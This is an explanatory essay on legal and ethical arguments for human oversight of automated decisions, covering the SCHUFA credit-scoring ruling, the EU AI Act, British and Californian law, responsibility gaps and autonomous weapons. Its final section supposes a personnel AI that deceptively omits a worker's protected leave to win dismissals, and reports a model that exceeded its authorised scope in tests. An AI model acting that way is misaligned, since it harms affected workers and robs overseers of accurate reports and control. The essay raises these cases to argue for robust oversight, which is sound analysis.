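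A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and told it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It also argued that it made no decisions, because its business partners decided whether to lend.

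The court applied the three conditions in Article 22:

1. There must be a decision.
2. It must be based solely on automated processing.
3. It must have legal effects or similarly significant effects on the person.

The CJEU read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the third condition, the German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing a score is already an automated decision when the score plays such a determining role. It also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, so the prohibition applies even if the person does not object.

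The court wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation of the logic from SCHUFA, since SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could not get it from the bank either, because banks generally don't have that information.

None of the three conditions concerns the accuracy of the score. The calculation would have counted as a decision even if SCHUFA's predictions had been flawless, because the banks relied on them so heavily. The court mentioned the risks of error and discrimination in explaining the purpose of Article 22, but the loophole it closed had more to do with whether people could get reasons they could contest.

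The judgment did not ban credit scoring. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to decide whether the score had played a determining role in this case, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA had met the requirements for a lawful automated decision.

SCHUFA's secrecy also shows that people may lack reasons they can contest even when a system is simple. Suppose a score falls by 40 points for every late payment on record, and an applicant with one false entry is 20 points short of what the bank requires. If she knew this, she could see that she was refused the loan because of the false entry. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar problem with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. Its maker publishes little about how it works, although researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. In such cases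 the company could provide the reasons by publishing the formula, without having a person make the decision.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including software for hiring and credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of its rules on human oversight. The company that supplies a system must design it so that the people who oversee it can:

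- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The stated aim of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Most of the abilities it lists for human overseers concern noticing and correcting errors, and it doesn't give the person affected a hearing or a right to contest the result. It therefore depends more on the semantic gap than Article 22 of the GDPR does. The gap isn't its only justification, however, because fundamental rights include more than accuracy, and a stop button would be useful even if a system understood everything.

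Article 14 mentions automation bias but not the opposite mistake, overruling good advice. It requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of the bias, and doesn't require anyone to measure whether they catch errors. This is a modest requirement, given that trained professionals in experiments have often combined an AI's advice badly with their own judgement.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces on camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate. Suppose each reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. Both would confirm only 4% if their mistakes were independent, but close to 20% if the same strong resemblances fooled them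 both. Requiring two confirmations also loses more true matches. If each reviewer independently rejected 10% of true matches, 19% would be lost.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act with a law known as the AI Omnibus, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July 2026. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

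### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*) when it left the EU, but a 2025 law, the Data (Use and Access) Act, replaces Article 22 of the British version with four new articles. These treat a decision as fully automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. On 28 January 2026, only the power to make regulations under the new articles was in force.

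The EU starts from a general prohibition, but the new articles let an organisation automate most decisions if it informs people, lets them make representations, and lets them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or political opinions. The safeguards serve people's interest in being heard and in having reasons they can contest. They also suggest that legislators don't object to automated decisions in themselves if the person can respond, and so give respect for the person less weight than they might under a general prohibition.

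"Meaningful" is a vague standard. It excludes a person who presses "approve" without looking, but what else it requires is less clear. The rate at which reviewers change decisions is a poor guide. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99% of the time, almost as often as someone who approves everything. A high rate of agreement also fits the SCHUFA court's description of a score that determines the outcome. A better test would examine what the reviewer saw, whether she had time to read it, and whether she corrected errors planted to test her.

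The responsible minister can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement, but Parliament has to approve them. This democratic process can settle some of the uncertainty about a vague term without requiring ministers to review individual cases.

### California's law on dismissals

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is narrower and more specific. Employers may not dismiss or discipline an employee by relying solely on an automated system. According to the official summary on CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the act became law on 30 September 2026 and applies from 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described it as the first such law in the United States when the legislature passed it.

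If an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a person has to corroborate its output. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the reviewer can use the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. The employer must notify the employee that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output, and must name someone to contact. The employee can also ask for a description of the personal data the system used.

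The arguments for the law included both kinds of reason. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, warned that automated systems can fail to account for the complexity of human behaviour. One company's AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost their bonuses. A journalist got consistently high scores from a hiring tool by reading out an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German. In both examples, the system misread the case. Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, also argued that AI must remain "a tool controlled by humans", which is a claim about authority and would hold even for a tool that made no mistakes.

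The final law gives less protection than some of its supporters wanted. It doesn't cover hiring, although the hiring tool was one of the most striking examples of a system that had learned the wrong thing. The June draft would have required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", but the final law requires corroboration, which may amount to checking the system's own data. A reviewer who had only the count of "unsafe events" could honestly confirm that it was correct without learning that another car had caused the incident, which the delivery van's footage would show.

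The official summary mentions no right to a hearing before dismissal and no right of appeal, so the law does more to correct errors and provide reasons than to let employees be heard. A collective agreement can also explicitly waive the law's protection. This waiver makes sense if the law is meant to protect workers' interests, which a union can bargain over, but it would be odd if the law rested on the principle that a machine should never decide to dismiss anyone.

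### Responsibility without control

Burton and colleagues explain why having a person approve each decision may not ensure that somebody is accountable for it. On the account they use, which goes back to Aristotle, a person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over the action for it to reflect their intentions, and knew enough about the action and its likely consequences. Ignorance that results from negligence does not excuse them.

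A *responsibility gap* opens when a system causes harm and nobody meets both conditions for responsibility. The engineers could not foresee what the system would do, and the user could not understand why it did it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias, who first described the problem, wrote that in such cases "no one has enough control over the machine's actions". Burton and colleagues trace the gap to the complexity of the setting, the complexity of the system and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. Better understanding might help with the first two causes but not the third, so the gap could remain even if the system interpreted every case correctly.

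A doctor who has the final say over the AI Clinician's advice on sepsis saves little effort if she works out the treatment herself before looking at the recommendation. But if she accepts whatever the system recommends, it is doing more than advising her. Under time pressure she will probably simply accept its recommendations more often, although the decision will still formally be hers.

The American researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and a human reviewer who takes the blame can similarly protect the company that built the system or the organisation that bought it. This is a serious objection to any rule that requires a human signature but gives the signer no time, no independent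 information and no practical freedom to disagree.

Accountability can still rest with the people who do have control. A hospital chooses which system to buy, how many cases each doctor reviews and whether anyone measures the errors doctors miss. If it never checks, its ignorance of those errors looks negligent. Compensation is a separate matter, because the law can make the hospital or the manufacturer pay an injured patient even if nobody deserves blame. Burton and colleagues call the failure to secure such payment the *liability gap*.

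Some decisions also need public authorization before a system makes them. Burton and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle and could keep traffic moving by illegally crossing a solid line. Human drivers often cross it, and the drivers behind may expect them to. Even if a self-driving car understood the situation perfectly, legislators should decide whether cars may break the rule, and they can decide it once for all cars. Courts face a similar question with tools that predict reoffending. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that these tools leave out sex, although treating women like men can overstate the risk that women will reoffend. Better predictions wouldn't settle whether the law should allow a formula to treat the sexes differently.

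### Autonomous weapons

People use both kinds of reason in the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The laws of war require armed forces to distinguish fighters from civilians. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a shepherd guarding his animals or a soldier about to surrender, and he may look much the same to a sensor in each case. An attacker must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, which requires weighing things that have no common unit. Opponents of these weapons argue that a machine can't be trusted with either judgement.

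Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that frightened, exhausted soldiers judge targets badly and that a machine might eventually make fewer mistakes. An objection based only on the risk of misidentification would weaken as the machines improved. Many opponents therefore argue that nobody could properly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by a machine, or that letting a program decide that a person should die violates that person's dignity. The objection about dignity would still apply if the machine always chose lawful targets.

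These reasons don't apply equally to every weapon. A system that shoots down incoming missiles destroys objects, so the objection from dignity hardly applies. Somebody should still be accountable if it hits an airliner. Such a system may have to act within seconds. An operator who must approve each shot in that time can do little more than trust the screen, and she may become a moral crumple zone if something goes wrong.

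Many participants in the debate call for *meaningful human control*. The phrase raises the same difficulty as Britain's "meaningful human involvement", with much higher stakes. The two conditions for responsibility partly clarify what it means. A commander who knows what a weapon is likely to do, limits where and for how long it can operate, and can call it off may have more control than someone who approves each target from a blurred image. That would do much to ensure accountability, but it would not satisfy someone who believes that a person must decide on each death.

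### Doubts about a right to a human decision

The American legal scholar Aziz Huq has questioned whether people should have a right to a human decision. The evidence on formulas and reviewers partly supports this doubt. If a person would make more mistakes than the system, the right could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. A right to an accurate, well-tested system might serve them better.

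Human decisions also don't always provide the other things people want from them. Burton and colleagues warn that a clinician's explanation of a decision may be a rationalisation made up afterwards, so a human's reasons can be as hard to check as a machine's. Officials can cite procedure to avoid taking responsibility, and a judge who spends five minutes on a case gives people little chance to be heard. Some people might also prefer a program to an official they suspect of prejudice.

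One reply is to let the person affected choose. Someone who asks for a human reviewer after a refusal accepts the risk of human error to get a hearing, and that risk is small if the worst outcome is another refusal. But the choice can affect others. If a hospital has only one intensive care bed and a patient persuades a doctor to overrule the system, someone else goes without the bed. The case for a right to choose human review is stronger where a mistaken human decision would mainly cost the organisation money, as with a loan, than where it would deprive another patient of care.

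Applicants could also have a human hearing without a human decision. An official could listen to them, enter any new facts and explain the result, while the system applied the rule. This would preserve most of the accuracy, and perhaps most of what people want from a hearing. Whether it would be enough depends on whether applicants are entitled to a decision by someone who could be moved to make an exception. Exceptions allow both mercy and favouritism, and societies have long disagreed about how much discretion officials should have.

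### A system with other aims

Human oversight is also needed because a system may understand a situation fully and still pursue a goal its operators don't want. This reason becomes more important as systems understand more. For example, a personnel system might be trained with rewards for reducing staff costs. It might correctly interpret a record showing that a worker is on protected leave, but omit the leave from its report because managers approve more dismissals when it isn't mentioned.

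In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A system that exceeds its limits may have aims of its own or may have misread the instruction, but its operators need to be able to stop it in either case.

A reviewer checking for misread cases can start from the system's own summary. But if the system may be steering her, she needs evidence that it did not select, such as the original leave records or a conversation with the worker. She also needs a way to stop the system that it can't interfere with. A system that understood people better would also be better at predicting which omissions a busy manager would overlook.
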